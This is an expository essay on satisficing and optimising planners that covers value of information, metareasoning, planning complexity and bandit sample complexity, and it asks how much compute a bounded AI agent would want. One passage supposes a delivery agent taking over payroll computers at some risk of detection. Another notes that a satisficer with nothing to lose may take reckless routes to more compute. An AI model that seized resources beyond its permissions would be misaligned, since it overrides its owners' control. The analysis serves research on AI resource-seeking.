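Kinniment's player stops on reaching a threshold, as a satisficer would, but chose that threshold because it gives the highest payoff after fees. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that this is still optimising, even when it leads to the same choice as satisficing. An optimiser that counts search costs stops because it expects looking further to cost more than it would gain, whereas a satisficer stops because what it has is good enough.

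As in Simon's house sale, the optimiser also needs more information, in this case the fee and how the ticket values are distributed. A satisficer can manage with a checklist. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he once listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, so he bought it.

A satisficer can have high standards. Schmidtz gives the example of someone whose idea of a satisfactory life is to be a millionaire by thirty. At the ticket machine, a satisficer buys an average of 50 tickets with a level of 0.98 and a million with a level of 0.999999, whatever the tickets cost.

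People mostly satisfice because they have other things to do with their time. Goh, in *We Are Optimizers*, calls this instrumental satisficing and contrasts it with genuine satisficing, which means stopping even if the time saved had no other use. Goh thinks genuine satisficing can't be rational. Any good reason to prefer the good-enough option must rest on something valuable about it, and once the agent counts that value, the option is no longer second best. Schmidtz defends satisficing as a way to end a search, but agrees with Goh once the search is over. A seller who holds offers of $200,000 and $210,000, and prefers the larger, can't justify taking the smaller by saying it is satisfactory. Michael Slote thinks taking it can be rational even without a justification.

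Whether a planner genuinely satisfices matters more for predicting its compute use than whether genuine satisficing is rational. Simon's economic actors satisfice only instrumentally, which is why a faster computer might lead them to raise their standard. Schmidtz describes house hunters who find a satisfactory house within five minutes, decide that their standard was too pessimistic, and keep looking with a higher one. An AI system that could revise its own stopping rule might reason the same way. If it concluded that the rule existed to save compute, it would raise its standard whenever compute became cheaper, and over time its demand for compute would look like an optimiser's.

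### What another piece of information is worth

The ticket machine prints exact values, but a real planner only has estimates, which it can improve by learning more. Bostrom's definition of the value of information can be written as a formula. Let U(a) be the payoff from action a and let y be what the agent might learn. The value of learning y is then:

E[max over a of E(U(a) | y)] − max over a of E(U(a))

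In the left-hand term, the agent picks the best action separately for each thing it might learn, while in the right-hand term it has to pick one action for all of them. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that the difference is never negative, although Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits Leonard Savage with showing this in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

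Good's result holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Good assumed that the information is free and that getting it changes only the agent's beliefs. The second assumption fails if the delivery agent phones every customer at six in the morning to ask when they will be in, because the calls may drive customers away even if the agent learns a lot.

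Suppose a goal is all-or-nothing, with success worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent's best plan succeeds with probability q. Information can't raise that probability above 1, so it is worth at most 1 − q. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) derives an exact value for an agent that has to identify the right answer, showing that a computation is worth the expected rise in the agent's confidence in its best guess. If the delivery agent has a schedule that works with 95% probability, everything it could learn about tomorrow's traffic is worth at most a twentieth of a successful day. The true figure is probably lower, because on some days no schedule would work.

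The same ceiling applies to extra compute, which limits how much risk is worth taking to get it. Suppose a bounded-goal maximiser has a delivery schedule with a 95% chance of success. It could take over the payroll computers to improve the schedule, but with probability r someone would notice and cancel the deliveries. Even if the extra computers made the schedule perfect, its chance of success would be 1 − r, so taking them would lower that chance whenever r is above 5%. If the original plan were 99.9999% certain, a risk of more than one in a million would be too much. Tuisov's framework covers only computations that don't affect the outside world. Seizing computers does affect it, so this comparison has to include how other people would respond.

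By contrast, an agent with no plan has a q close to zero, so it has almost nothing to lose, and even a risky way of getting more compute may look worthwhile. This applies to both plan satisficers and maximisers, but a satisficer can be more reckless. Suppose the best schedule so far works with 91% probability and the standard is 95%. A maximiser that took the risk could lose a plan worth 0.91 to it, whereas a satisficer that treats everything below its standard as equally worthless, and can't report failure, would have nothing to lose.

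Once a plan satisficer has a plan that passes, further information is worth nothing to it, because no other plan would score higher by its standard. This limits its demand for information, but it also gives the agent no reason of its own to check an estimate that might be wrong. If its owners want it to check, they have to make checking part of the standard.

Tuisov constructs cases in which the most informative computation is almost useless, even to a maximiser. In a delivery version, tomorrow's van is equally likely to be red or white, and a bridge has a 10% chance of closing. Finding out the colour resolves more uncertainty (one bit, against about half a bit for the bridge), but only the bridge affects the schedule. Conversely, when the possible loss is bounded, an observation that carries very little information about what matters can't be worth much.

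Information doesn't always have diminishing returns. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, show that the first small improvement in a signal can be worth nothing, and that under some conditions each further improvement is worth more than the one before. For example, traffic data for a single street may never change the schedule, even if data for the whole ring road changes it every day. So an agent may have good reason to want either a lot of data or none, although the data's total value still can't exceed the agent's remaining chance of failure.

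### Checking a plan that probably works

A bounded-goal maximiser should be most likely to go on forever when checking its plan, but the benefit of each check shrinks quickly. Suppose the agent has a plan with a 1% chance of failing, and success is worth 1. Each check, with a repair if it finds a fault, cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and each later check by a tenth as much as the one before.

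When each check costs 10⁻⁶, the fourth gains 0.000009, nine times its cost. A fifth would gain 0.0000009, slightly less than its cost, so the agent stops after 4 checks. At a cost of 10⁻⁹, it makes 7. Dividing the cost per check by a thousand adds only three checks, and the total cost falls from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁹. If checks cost nothing, as for Bostrom's paperclip counter, the agent never stops, because every check still gains something.

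A maximiser will soon stop checking if each check really does make it lose something it values, even a very small amount. The loss doesn't have to be money. If each recount of the paperclips carried a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking one beyond repair, the maximiser would stop after 7 checks.

The number of checks a plan satisficer makes depends on the probability of success it requires, not on the resources each check takes. If a plan already has a 99% chance of working, a satisficer that requires 95% makes no checks, while one that requires 99.99% makes two.

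The 1% is an assumption about how good the plan was when the agent found it, and a plan from a blind search may be far worse. Suppose only one candidate in a thousand is acceptable, and a check passes every acceptable plan but also one bad plan in ten. Bad plans are so common that about 99% of the plans that pass a single check are bad. To be at least 95% sure that an accepted plan is good, the agent needs 5 independent checks of this kind. If only one candidate in a million is acceptable, it needs 8. The agent therefore needs more checks when acceptable plans are rarer, but this increase is small compared with the increase in searching, from a thousand candidates to a million.

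These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes, but real checks often share a cause of error. If every check relies on the same map, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an error in the map will make the schedule fail, repeated checking can't bring the doubt below 0.0001. An agent that ignored this would make 4 checks, each with a disutility of one millionth, and conclude that its doubt had fallen to one millionth, when it was still about 100 times larger.

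An agent that did notice the problem would stop repeating the check and look for a second map, which could be worth up to 0.0001 to it, the cost of a hundred of the original checks. Shared errors can therefore leave an agent needing more information instead of more computation, and it may have to look for that information outside its own computer.

### Thinking about when to stop thinking

A planner can usually choose among several computations. The delivery agent could simulate another route, look more closely at its best one, or recheck an estimate of unloading times. Metareasoning means reasoning about which of these to do next and when to stop and act. In 1968, I. J. Good proposed that a chess program could control its search by estimating how much each computation would improve its choice of move. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general method and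 tried it on the board game Othello.

The central quantity is the value of computation. Following Russell and Wefald, *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul, Krueger and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act on its best option.

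In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove a general upper limit on the average number of computations such an agent will do. Each computation costs c. If the agent stops now, it gets the expected value of its best current option. If it continues, it gets at most the expected value it would have with perfect information, minus c for each computation. Continuing is therefore worthwhile only if the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For the plan with a 1% chance of failing and checks that cost a millionth, the limit is 10,000 computations. The agent in that example made only 4, so the limit can be far above the actual number, but it holds for every kind of computation.

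The limit applies to the average, and a particular search can run much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one in three or two in three. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. Whenever successes and failures are equal, it knows no more than it did at the start, so if another simulation was worth its cost then, it still is. The results are very unlikely to keep returning to a tie for long, but they can do so for any number of simulations. An agent that makes the right decision at every step can therefore spend more on simulations than the choice was worth.

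In other cases, the number of simulations worth running has a firm maximum. If the uncertain option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative has a known value, the best policy never uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. When c is 0.001, the maximum is 247.

One shortcut is to consider only whether the next computation is worth doing on its own. This rule is optimal for the ticket machine, but in general it makes an agent stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations, and the first may achieve nothing by itself. Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut never makes an agent continue when the best policy would stop.

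They also tested a stopping rule in Go by modifying Pachi, a strong Go program. The modified program stopped simulating games for a move once the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with a threshold of one millionth and 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version with the standard search method. The gain didn't come from early stopping alone, because the new rule also changed how the program chose which moves to simulate. The rule helped most when the number of simulations per move was moderate. With few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with a great many, the saved simulations did little to improve later moves.

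The program had a reason to save simulations, even though nobody charged it for them, because each one it used now was unavailable for a later move. Any agent with a limited budget and more tasks to come has a similar reason to economise, even if it cares only about those tasks. The same trade-off also gives it a reason to want a bigger budget, since what it gives up by using a simulation now is roughly what it would gain from having one more.

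Deciding when to stop searching also takes computation time. Suppose the delivery agent has used nine of its ten minutes on the server and must decide whether the last minute is worth using. A good estimate might take thirty seconds, but deciding whether the estimate is worth thirty seconds would require another estimate, and so on without end. Simon objected to optimal search rules on similar grounds. Schmidtz applies the objection to choosing toothpaste, where finding the exact moment to stop comparing brands might take information that isn't worth collecting.

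Calculating exactly whether further search is worthwhile is often harder than solving the original problem. Tuisov notes that the full value of a computation is generally intractable to compute, because it depends on every later choice the computation might lead to. Even in the simple case where the number of simulations has a firm maximum, the time needed to compute the best policy grows as 1/c², where c is the cost per simulation. If c is one millionth, the calculation takes on the order of a trillion steps, for a search of at most about 250,000 simulations. It is worth doing only if a simulation takes far longer than a step of the calculation, or if the agent can reuse the policy many times.

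In practice, planners escape the regress by adopting a rule without proving that it is the best one. Hay and colleagues found their threshold of one millionth by playing calibration games beforehand, so the program didn't have to work it out during play. A plan satisficer has even less to work out, because it stops once it finds a plan that meets its aspiration level. But somebody has to choose that level. If the delivery firm asks for 99.99% when 95% would have done, the agent will search for as long as that takes and never work out that the extra hours weren't worth it.

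## Complexity theory: how much computation an acceptable plan takes

A planner that draws candidates blindly needs 1/p draws on average, but most planners can rule out many candidates without examining them. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem takes when the planner may use any method, and how fast that amount grows with the problem's size. Settling for a good-enough plan makes planning easy in some domains, where a modest agent has little need for more compute, but it makes almost no difference in others.

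### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n³ for a problem with n parts. Researchers usually count a problem as easy if it has such an algorithm. With 50 parts, n³ is 125,000 steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second finishes in a fraction of a second. At that speed, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 13 days for the same problem and about 40 trillion years for one with 100 parts.

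NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than 500 km?" is in NP because a computer can quickly add up the length of a proposed tour. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nearly all researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Most of the hardness results below depend on this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

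PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and are at least as hard as every problem in NP. For some PSPACE-complete planning problems, the shortest plan is so long that writing it down takes exponential time.

### Blocks on a table

Blocksworld is a toy domain that planning researchers have studied for decades. Cubical blocks stand in stacks on a large table, the only action is to move one block from the top of a stack, and the goal is a different arrangement. One way to reach the goal is to put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that this takes at most two moves per block, and that a computer can write out the plan in time proportional to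 the size of the problem (linear time).

A small refinement, moving only misplaced blocks, guarantees a plan at most twice as long as the shortest. A block is misplaced if it, or any block underneath it, is in the wrong place. Every misplaced block has to move at least once, and this method never moves one more than twice. Gupta and Nau's version, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, takes time proportional to n³. Later versions take linear time.

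Finding the *shortest* plan, however, is NP-hard. Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to deadlocks. Suppose block A sits on C and block D sits on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go to its final place until the other is out of the way, so one has to go on the table first, which takes an extra move. When deadlocks overlap, moving one block to the table may break several, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all. The length of the shortest plan is the number of misplaced blocks plus the size of that set.

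With 10,000 misplaced blocks, the simple method therefore gives a plan of at most 20,000 moves, and no plan has fewer than 10,000. A plan satisficer that accepts anything up to twice the shortest length can find a plan almost at once. But Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, reports a proof by Bart Selman that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the shortest length unless P = NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, the problem goes from easy to hard somewhere between accepting plans up to twice the shortest length and accepting only those at most a tiny fraction of a percent longer than the shortest.

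Small changes to the domain can also change how much computation an acceptable plan takes. If the table has room for only a few stacks, finding some plan is still easy. If the blocks also come in different sizes and no block may rest on a smaller one, then in some problems even the shortest plan is exponentially long in the number of blocks. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle of this sort, and with 64 discs it takes at least 18 quintillion moves. A child can learn the rule for choosing each move, but settling for a good-enough plan can't reduce the number of moves, because that is already the minimum.

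### Sorting the benchmark domains

Since 1998, researchers have compared general-purpose planning programs at the International Planning Competitions, on problems such as delivering parcels, running lifts and scheduling satellite observations. Many of the programs are satisficing planners, which Green defines in *Satisfycing Planners* as planners that look for any plan, regardless of quality, as quickly as possible. This is the lowest aspiration level a planner can have if its plans must work.

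*Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, by Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, classifies the domains of the first four planning competitions by the plan quality a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. The table counts the 24 domains and variants in Helmert's fuller account, and its classifications assume that P ≠ NP.

| The best that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | Domains | Examples |
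|---|---|---|
| The best plan | 6 | Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) |
| A plan within some constant factor of the best, but not arbitrarily close to it | 7 | Blocksworld, Logistics (parcels travel by truck and aeroplane) |
| Some plan, but not within any constant factor of the best | 3 | Driverlog (trucks need drivers, who have to walk to them) |
| No plan | 5 | Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel), the card game FreeCell |
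| No plan, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long | 3 | Airport (aircraft taxi without blocking each other), Assembly |

In ten of the 24, finding the best plan is hard but finding an acceptable one is easy. In six, even the best plan is easy to find, and in the other eight, finding any plan at all is hard.

Helmert found that where a constant-factor guarantee exists, a simple greedy method that achieves one goal at a time can usually provide it. In a delivery domain, this method delivers one parcel before planning for the next. Better plans are harder to find largely because one action can help with several goals. A single trip might serve five customers, and the planner has to find the combination of trips that serves everyone with the fewest moves. Gupta and Nau explain the deadlocks in Blocksworld in much the same way. A plan satisficer can often ignore these savings, which is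 why accepting a worse plan makes planning so much easier in these domains.

Helmert analysed two families of delivery domains and found that a polynomial-time algorithm can find some plan in every version with unlimited fuel, but in no version with limited fuel unless P = NP. He suggests this may be because a fuel limit caps the number of journeys, which makes finding any plan much like finding the best one.

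Promised delivery hours can have the same effect. Suppose every parcel is due by noon. If the shortest possible tour ends at 10:00, almost any sensible route will meet the deadline. If it ends at 11:58, the agent has to find that tour or one almost as short, so it is again solving the travelling salesman problem. The same request is harder to meet when there is less slack, which is the gap between what the firm asked for and the best possible result. The agent may not know how much slack there is until it has searched.

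### When any plan at all is hard to find

General-purpose planners have to accept problems from any domain, usually written in a language descended from STRIPS, a planning system from around 1970. In the simplest version, a state of the world is a list of facts, each true or false. Each action is defined by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A hundred facts can describe about 10³⁰ states.

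Deciding whether a problem in this language has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Finding an optimal plan is no harder, as Helmert notes, so accepting a suboptimal plan does not reduce the worst-case complexity over all problems the language can express.

The Airport domain shows that this can happen in a problem with a practical purpose. Each aircraft has to reach a parking position or a runway by moving along taxiway segments, and it may not enter a segment if that would bring it too close to another aircraft. Helmert proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete by showing that the domain contains a known puzzle about sliding tokens around a graph. Solving some airports built from these puzzles takes exponentially many moves. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when at most one move is possible at any time and the planner only has to follow the forced sequence to see where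 it leads.

Assembly, by contrast, is hard because some of its problems require very long plans. The task is to build an object from parts, some of which go into a component temporarily and come out again later. Every such problem has a solution. But Helmert constructed a series of objects in which each one requires building the two before it, so the number of actions grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. The fiftieth object takes more than 12 billion actions. The proof describes the plan in a few lines, so an agent could follow it with little computation, and building the object sooner would require more workers rather than more computing power.

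### Looking ahead when outcomes are uncertain

In the domains discussed so far, every action has a known result. A Markov decision process is the standard model for planning when results are uncertain. At each step, the agent sees which state it is in, chooses an action and receives a reward. It then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Classical algorithms for finding a good policy (a rule for what to do in each state) take time that grows with the number of states, so they are impractical for problems with very many states.

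Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to avoid this dependence. Their planner works out only what to do in the state it is in now, using a simulator:

- For each of the k available actions, it simulates the action C times and notes the rewards and the new states.
- It does the same from each of those new states, and so on to a depth of H steps, which produces a tree.
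- Starting from the bottom, it estimates the value of each action as its reward plus the average value of the states that followed. A reward that comes one step later counts for slightly less.
- It gives each state the value of its best action, works back to the top, and takes the action that looks best there.

The tree has about (kC)^H branches, however many states the world has. The planner uses only the average over what might happen next, and a few samples can estimate that average well even though they represent the full range of possibilities poorly. But the number of branches grows exponentially with H. With two actions and three samples of each, looking ten steps ahead takes about 60 million branches, and looking eleven steps ahead takes about 360 million.

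Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth altogether. Their example is a tree with two choices at each of H steps and a reward at one of the 2^H endpoints. No earlier step indicates where the reward is, so any planner that reliably finds it has to try a large fraction of the endpoints. This is blind search again, with p equal to one in 2^H. In this tree, a thousand times as much compute lets the planner search about ten steps further ahead.

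The number of simulated steps in the guarantee is far above the lower limit. In a problem with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, and each later step counting 10% less than the one before, no policy can be worth more than 10. To guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best, the formula in the paper requires more than 10^1,300 simulated steps. The hidden-reward argument shows only that some problems need roughly 4 million. Figures like the first come from proofs that a method works in every case, and they are useless for predicting how many steps a particular case will take.

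Even in the hidden-reward tree, the lower limit depends heavily on the standard. It rises from about 4 million to about 14 trillion if the agent must come within 0.01 of the best instead of 0.1, because rewards further in the future then become large enough to matter.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

The delivery agent doesn't know the exact state of the roads. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only clues about its state and has to choose based on everything it has seen so far. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several versions of this problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best. Some of these results are unconditional, and others assume that certain complexity classes, such as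 P and NP, are different. Lowering the standard from "best" to "at least half as good as the best" works well in Blocksworld but doesn't make these problems easy.

With no limit on how far ahead an agent plans, the question of whether a good enough plan exists can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves this for an agent that has only probabilistic information about its state. Such an agent can list every finite plan and calculate each one's chance of success. If one is good enough, the agent will eventually find it. If none is, it will search forever, and there is no general method for finding out that it should stop. In that case, a planner that can't give up is in the same position as Minsky's machine with an unprovable conjecture,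 and more computers wouldn't help it find a plan.

Lowering the standard does help when the agent wants a policy close to the best in some restricted class, instead of close to the best possible. Kearns, Mansour and Ng study this case in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. The delivery agent might consider only rules of the form "wait this many minutes at a closed bridge, then take the detour", which leaves one number to choose. If the class is simple enough, the amount of simulation needed doesn't depend on the number of states. For classes whose rules vary smoothly, some methods improve a rule step by step, and the computation for each step grows only in proportion to the horizon. The guarantee doesn't cover how good the best rule in the class is, so if all the rules are bad, the one the agent finds will be bad too.

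### Typical problems and good guesses

Worst-case results describe the hardest problems in a domain, which may be nothing like the ones an agent meets. They also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't apply directly to a problem of fixed size. FreeCell generalised to a deck of any size is NP-hard, but the theory gives no useful limit on the difficulty of the ordinary game, which uses 52 cards and has a finite number of deals. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use. Helmert proved that a machine-shop domain called Schedule has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best plan, but for the competition problems his proof gives a running time that grows as n^614,400, which he says is not practical.

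Averaging over random problems is an alternative that has worked badly for planning. In a model of random problems devised by Tom Bylander, a very simple procedure solves the vast majority by repeatedly applying any action that increases the number of goals achieved, until none does. Helmert remarks that this procedure is useless for every interesting application. Jussi Rintanen generated deliberately hard random problems, on which a planner based on logical satisfiability easily beat FF, a planner that follows rough estimates of the distance to the goal. On the competition problems, modelled on practical tasks, FF usually wins by a huge margin. Random problems apparently lack the structure that makes practical ones manageable, although researchers also designed some planners with the competition problems in mind.

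FF computes its estimates as if actions never made anything false. A van that drives from the depot to the station then counts as being in both places, and a full tank stays full. Plans for this simplified problem are much easier to find, and their length roughly indicates how many actions the real problem still requires. *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) found that in 12 of 30 benchmark domains, an idealised version of this estimate would lead FF to a plan in polynomial time.

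An estimate of this kind is called a heuristic, and a planner can also learn one from experience. Kearns and colleagues mention that their planner, which otherwise assigns zero to the states at the bottom of its tree, could use an existing estimate of how good each one is. If each later step counts 10% less, replacing zero with an estimate that has a tenth of the error lets the planner look 22 fewer steps ahead for the same accuracy at the top. In a tree with two branches per step, that cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million.

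Learning such an estimate beforehand takes compute and data of its own. Heuristics also have limits. According to *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, P would equal NP if a fast heuristic were always accurate to within a fixed number of steps in any of the competition domains that are NP-hard to optimise. A plan satisficer doesn't need that accuracy in many domains, because an estimate that is badly wrong about a plan's length may still lead it to a plan that works.

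### Exponential growth and the demand for hardware

When planning takes exponential time, greater difficulty often doesn't make an agent want more hardware, because even a large increase in hardware only slightly raises the size of task it can do. If a task of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and the agent can run 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, it can do tasks up to size 40. With a thousand times as much hardware, it can do tasks up to size 50. Suppose the agent has failed at a task and knows only that its size is between 41 and 200, with every size equally likely. The extra hardware then gives it a 1 in 16 chance of success. An agent that has anything else to do, or anything to lose by getting the hardware, may well do better to report failure.

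If the task took n³ steps instead, the same agent could handle tasks of size 10,000, and a thousand times as much hardware would let it handle tasks ten times as large. Extra compute is much more useful for such tasks, but an agent planning deliveries for one van will rarely need it. The demand for hardware should therefore be greatest for tasks that are only slightly out of reach, and for very large tasks where the number of steps grows slowly with size, such as simulating the traffic of a whole country. Determining how much today's AI models gain from extra compute requires experiments.

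A satisficer that can't report failure and has nothing to lose will keep trying even when its odds are poor. Because the computation needed grows exponentially with lookahead, agents also have a reason to look for a better method before more hardware, since a heuristic that removes 22 steps of lookahead helps as much as 4 million extra computers.

A planner can also make the problem easier by acquiring something other than compute. In Helmert's delivery domains, finding any plan stops being hard once the fuel limit is removed. If the delivery agent's tour barely fits before noon, a second van could help more than a thousand servers, because with enough slack almost any sensible pair of routes will work. A plan satisficer facing a hard problem can therefore have a reason to want fuel, vans and space in place of more compute. But the agent could get the same slack without acquiring anything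 by asking the firm to move the deadline to two o'clock.

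## Statistics: how much information an acceptable plan takes

When good plans are common, an agent can find one with very little search, but it may still need information to tell that the plan is good. Suppose half of all candidate plans would work, and the agent must be at least 95% sure that a plan works before acting on it. Its only evidence is a test that a good plan passes 80% of the time and a bad plan passes 20% of the time.

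Before any test, the odds that a plan is good are 1 to 1. A good plan is four times as likely to pass as a bad one, so each pass multiplies the odds by 4. The odds are 4 to 1 (80%) after one pass, 16 to 1 (about 94%) after two, and 64 to 1 (about 98%) after three. The agent therefore needs three passes in a row to meet its standard. If the standard were 94%, two would be enough.

A failed test divides the odds that a plan is good by 4, so a plan that fails its first test is less likely to be good than an untested one. An agent that drops a plan whenever these odds fall below 1 to 1 goes through 2.6 plans and runs about 6.5 tests on average before it accepts one. If it could recognise a good plan on sight, it would look at two plans on average and run no tests.

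Real evidence is often much weaker than this. Suppose the delivery agent's schedule gets every parcel there on time on either 95% or 90% of days, with both equally likely, and the agent wants to be 95% sure that the figure is 95%. Each day without a late parcel multiplies the odds in favor of 95% by only 1.056, and each day with one halves them. A run of 55 days without a late parcel would be enough, but even the better schedule has only a 6% chance of producing one. Because some days will have late parcels, the agent needs about six months of records on average. More compute won't shorten this unless the agent can simulate the days accurately, which requires much the same records.

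### Options with unknown payoffs

Statisticians study this kind of learning with the multi-armed bandit, a model named after slot machines. An agent chooses among several options, called arms, and learns about an option only by trying it. Each option gives a random reward with an unknown average. In the simplest version, each option is a biased coin that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

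Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, asked how many trials it takes to find an option whose average is within ε of the best, with a probability of error of at most δ. They proved that for any method that can do this whatever the payoffs are, there are cases where the average number of trials is at least a constant times

(n/ε²) · ln(1/δ)

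where n is the number of options. Earlier researchers had found a method that needs only a larger constant times the same expression, so it describes the requirement correctly apart from the constant.

The proof starts with a set of coins, one slightly better than the rest. Suppose the agent picks that coin after hardly trying coin 7. If coin 7 were instead the best, the agent would probably have seen much the same results, so it would have made the same choice and been wrong. To keep its error rate down in both cases, it has to try every coin often enough to tell them apart. The ε² appears because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many trials.

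With 1,000 options, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, the expression is about 690,000. The constant in the proof is so small that the guaranteed minimum is only about 1,400 trials. Trying every option 2,900 times and choosing the one with the highest average is certainly enough, but takes 2.9 million trials. The bound is therefore much better for predicting how the number of trials changes than for estimating the number itself. Doubling the number of options doubles the number of trials, while reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million also only doubles it.

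Mannor and Tsitsiklis also considered an agent that knows the full list of average payoffs but not which option has which. The expression then becomes (1/ε²) · (n + ln(1/δ)), which in the example is about 101,000 instead of 690,000. The saving is in the average number of trials, so an unlucky agent may still need as many as it would without the list.

### Any option above a fixed level

"Near-best" is a demanding standard for a satisficer because whether an option meets it depends on all the other options. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes finding a near-best option from proving that it is one. If m of the n options are near-best, finding one takes about n/m random picks. To prove that it is near-best, the agent must try all n, because any option it hasn't tried might be far better.

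They illustrated the difference with readers' votes on 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest. A standard algorithm needed several million simulated votes to certify a caption whose share of "funny" votes was within 0.32 of the best. Their own algorithm settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than the standard one, but it gives no signal when it has finished.

A plan satisficer has to know when to stop, so it can't use an algorithm like that unmodified. It doesn't need one if its aspiration level is a fixed number, because it can then establish that an option is above the level from that option's results alone. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson show that when the acceptable options beat the rest by ε, finding one takes about 1/(pε²) trials, where p is the share of options that are acceptable. If 100 of the 1,000 options are acceptable and ε is 0.1, that is 1,000 trials,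 compared with 100,000 to find an option and prove it is near-best. Both figures leave out constants and the effect of δ.

Researchers call this problem good-arm identification. In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017), the agent reports every option above the level and stops when none remain. Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, study an agent much closer to a plan satisficer, which returns a single option above the level or answers "None". Suppose each payoff varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the best option is 0.1 above the level. Confirming that this option is above the level then takes about 200 · ln(1/δ) trials, where δ is the allowed probability of error, regardless of how many other options there are. Finding it takes further trials, and their number depends on how many options there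 are but hardly at all on δ.

The 200 is 2 divided by the square of the gap between the option and the level. At a gap of 0.01 it becomes 20,000, and at a gap of zero no number of trials is enough. Li and Cheung exclude a gap of zero from their analysis, but a delivery agent could easily face one close to it. If its best schedule works on almost exactly 95% of days, an agent that must determine whether the true rate is above or below 95% will collect records for as long as it is allowed to. Its owners can prevent this by letting it accept any schedule that might work on as few as 94% of days.

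### Settling on an option and using it

So far the agent has tested options before acting, but many agents learn while they work. The usual measure for them is satisficing regret, the total amount by which the options they use fall short of the level. If the level is 0.7 and the agent uses an option worth 0.6 for ten days, its satisficing regret is 1, and a later day at 0.9 doesn't reduce it.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, show that if at least one option exceeds the level, an agent can keep this total below a fixed amount no matter how long it works. For an agent measured against the best option, the total normally keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of time. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) had already derived bounds that suggested the same contrast.

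Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

- It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks at random one of the choices that algorithm made.
- It uses the chosen option a set number of times to collect data.
- It goes on using the option for as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays above the level. If the estimate falls below, it starts a new and longer round.

SELECT keeps checking the results of the option it is using. A simpler agent might stop checking once it found an option it was 99% sure was good enough, but in the 1% of cases where it was wrong, it would fall short forever. Continued checking requires no extra data because using the option produces the results anyway. The delivery agent, for example, finds out every evening which parcels were late.

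The fixed amount can still be large. Feng and colleagues prove that in hard cases it is at least on the order of the number of options divided by the gap between the best option and the level. For 1,000 options and a gap of 0.1, that is about 10,000, equivalent to 10,000 days of total failure when everything should have worked. A firm would go out of business long before its agent finished learning this way, so in practice the agent would need to know something about the options in advance.

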